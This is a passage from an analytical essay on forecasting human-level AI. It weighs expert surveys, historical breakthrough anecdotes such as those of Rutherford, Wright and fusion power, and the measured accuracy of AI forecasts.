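That calculation is probably too favourable because it assumes that researchers are the only scarce input. AI research also needs experiments, which use the same chips that run the AI researchers. Thirty-two times as many researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Nobody has measured how fast ideas get harder to find in AI nearly as precisely as they have for chips.

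AI research is in one way easier to automate than physics, because a computer can score much of the work. A program can train two small networks and measure which predicts text better, so an AI could search through thousands of variations without human judgement. This should work well for finding the many small improvements that make up part of algorithmic progress. It is less suited to finding a new paradigm, because an AI that keeps only the designs that do best in small tests could discard one whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with scale.

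## Expert surveys and past forecasts of breakthroughs

Several organisations have asked AI researchers whether present methods can reach human-level AI and when it will arrive. Most respondents to one survey doubted that scaling would be enough, but experts in other surveys gave human-level AI a fair chance of arriving within a few decades. How reliable these opinions are depends partly on how well experts have predicted past breakthroughs.

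### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a study of where the field was heading and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

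This supports the necessity claim, because anyone who thinks scaling will fail must think that AI needs something else. But what it needs could be fairly small. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the study's researchers saw in current systems, such as poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training. Adding something like reasoning training to present methods might fix some of these, while others might require replacing neural networks altogether. The question did not distinguish between these two possibilities or ask for a date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect human-level AI by 2032.

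Many respondents wanted more symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not match human intelligence. In AAAI's figures, 62% said at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 79% of those said it was relevant to their own research, so they may have been more inclined than their colleagues to think AI lacks reasoning. The 76% is probably also a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents.

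AAAI published the results in March 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old. Some respondents may have been thinking of earlier models when they ruled out scaling. Others might now consider reasoning training part of what was missing.

### Surveys that ask for a date

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, whereas a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. AI Impacts has run several such surveys, and the 2023 one was the latest large survey when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the subject for the research organisation RAND.

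AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts partly to the time businesses take to adopt new technology, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. More likely, most respondents had no settled date in mind and reacted to the wording.

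The sample may not be typical of the field either. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich declined because he thought many of the questions assumed that AI threatens human existence. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the forecast dates may be too early.

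The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same panel repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, which are mostly about world events.

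In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

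People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance only around 2057. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. A 20% chance by 2039 is still far too high to justify confidence that human-level AI is many decades away.

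Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, whose median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The same calculation on the 2026 answers gives about 40% by 2047, using a definition of AGI that is harder to meet in most respects.

### The split over scaling

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion by what people think AI still needs. Those who think scaling and small improvements will be enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs targeted innovations mostly expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think a new foundation is needed expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Another group expects economic change to be slow even if AGI arrives early.

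People who think more is missing from current AI tend to expect human-level AI later. But even those who agree that it requires new breakthroughs disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Yann LeCun, who believes that language models lack the ability to model the world and plan, accepts this requirement almost completely. Yet he wrote in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer, which gives little support to the idea that it must be far off.

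Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them. If so, progress would depend on human insight however much research AI automates. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train improve on genuinely new kinds of problem. They admit that nobody has a reliable way to distinguish real generalisation from very good pattern-matching, so the two sides might interpret the same result differently. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and it defines high-level machine intelligence in two incompatible ways, so readers should check its comparisons between surveys.)

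In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. This fairly describes expert disagreement, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Rutherford and Wright

People who distrust expert pessimism often cite Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", as *The Times* reported the next day. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech. He later recalled that he was crossing a street that autumn when he realised that an element that emits two neutrons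 for each one it absorbs could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. His colleagues had split atoms by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Refining it would not have produced a power station. But he wrongly inferred that no other method would work. In the terms used for AI, atomic power did need a breakthrough, as he thought, but he should not have dismissed it for that reason.

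The story also shows how much can remain to be done after the idea. Szilard did not know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits only in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor four years later. Szilard's idea followed the speech within weeks, but a working reactor took nine years. (Nuclear weapons, one of the largest measured jumps in any technology, came in 1945.)

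The other standard example is Wilbur Wright. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. He added that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since.

Wright made his forecast after a bad summer, in which the brothers' glider produced far less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes and made better tables of their own. This incremental work gave them what they needed for the breakthrough. The forecast also shows how little even the person closest to a discovery may know about when it will happen. But his account of it comes from a speech seven years later, when he may have been inclined to embellish the story. In legal testimony a few years after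 the speech, he remembered predicting only that nobody would fly within their lifetimes.

### Breakthroughs that came late

Fusion power is a well-known example of a breakthrough predicted too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel target (2.05 megajoules). But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and as of 2026 no fusion plant was selling electricity.

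Fusion researchers usually measure how close a hot plasma is to producing net power by combining its density, its temperature and how well it holds its heat. This measure rose roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. A field can therefore improve enormously for thirty years without reaching its goal, which supports the insufficiency claim.

Fusion missed its forecast dates partly because of funding. In 1976 American officials published a fusion plan with several levels of funding, and they thought the lowest might never produce a reactor. Actual spending later fell below that level. A missed date may therefore show that governments paid for less research than forecasters had assumed. In AI, by contrast, companies have spent far more in recent years than most people expected.

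Early AI researchers were overconfident too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was also too optimistic. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later.

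In an earlier analysis described by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. They found that experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and past forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. Many of the predictions were informal and vague, so these findings are a better reason to distrust confident dates than to favor later ones.

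### The effect of selective memory

People remember that Rutherford called the release of atomic energy moonshine because Szilard had his idea so soon afterwards. If nobody had found a way to release it for another century, few people would know about the remark. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts that something is decades away, and in 50 cases it happens within two years. If people retell 40 of those 50 cases but only ten of the other 950, then 80% of the stories in circulation are about forecasts that were quickly proved wrong, although only 5% of all the forecasts were.

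Correct guesses also look more impressive than they should, because nobody keeps a list of the wrong ones. For example, H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) has a scientist unlock atomic energy in 1933, the year Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

The anecdotes don't show how often sceptics are wrong, but they do show that a leading expert can be wrong by decades when the discovery is very near. Experts' failure to see how to build human-level AI therefore doesn't, on its own, justify near-certainty that it is far off. Forecasts for fusion and early AI were too optimistic, so near-certainty that human-level AI is close isn't justified either.

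### Measured accuracy

Forecasts written down in advance, with a date and a way to settle them, avoid this problem. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
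| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were far too pessimistic about mathematics and somewhat too optimistic about the altered images. They had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. Google's Minerva, which reached that score, was a large language model with extra training on scientific text. It wrote out its reasoning and gave the most common answer among many attempts. These methods all existed already, so the surprising result did not require a new paradigm.

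Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Sarma and colleagues also report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30%. If the chance is the same every year, these answers imply first-year chances of about 10% and 2%. AI systems produced proofs for two of the problems in little more than a year. If at least one proof is correct, that result was about five times as likely under the optimistic group's forecast as under the other group's, but even the optimistic group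 would not have expected it so soon.

The experts may still be too cautious. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. METR had already estimated that one model could do 16-hour tasks half the time. If the tasks it could do 80% of the time were only a tenth as long, or 1.6 hours, their length would have to double 2.3 times to reach eight hours. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in the second half of 2027. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

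Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The record supports this for mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reasoning training. That doesn't mean forecasts of human-level AI are also too late. A forecaster can badly underestimate AI test scores and still be right that a system with high scores lacks something important. Hinton understood better than most people how fast image recognition would improve, but he was wrong about how soon it would replace radiologists.

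On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2031 by the end of 2024. It then moved later, to about 2033 in early 2026, and was October 2032 that July. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland similarly moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*. 80,000 Hours warns that Metaculus's definition of AGI requires some robotics but leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, and that its forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

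These recent moves are weaker evidence of disappointment than they look. In the random-arrival model, the expected date gets a year later for every year that passes without a breakthrough. The Metaculus median was six or seven years away at the end of 2024 and still about six years away in July 2026, so forecasters had hardly changed their estimate of the remaining wait.

The earlier fall was much larger, from a wait of about fifty years to six or seven. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues find the fall more convincing because surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power all moved the same way. But the people behind these forecasts watched the same model releases and read one another's work,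 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.
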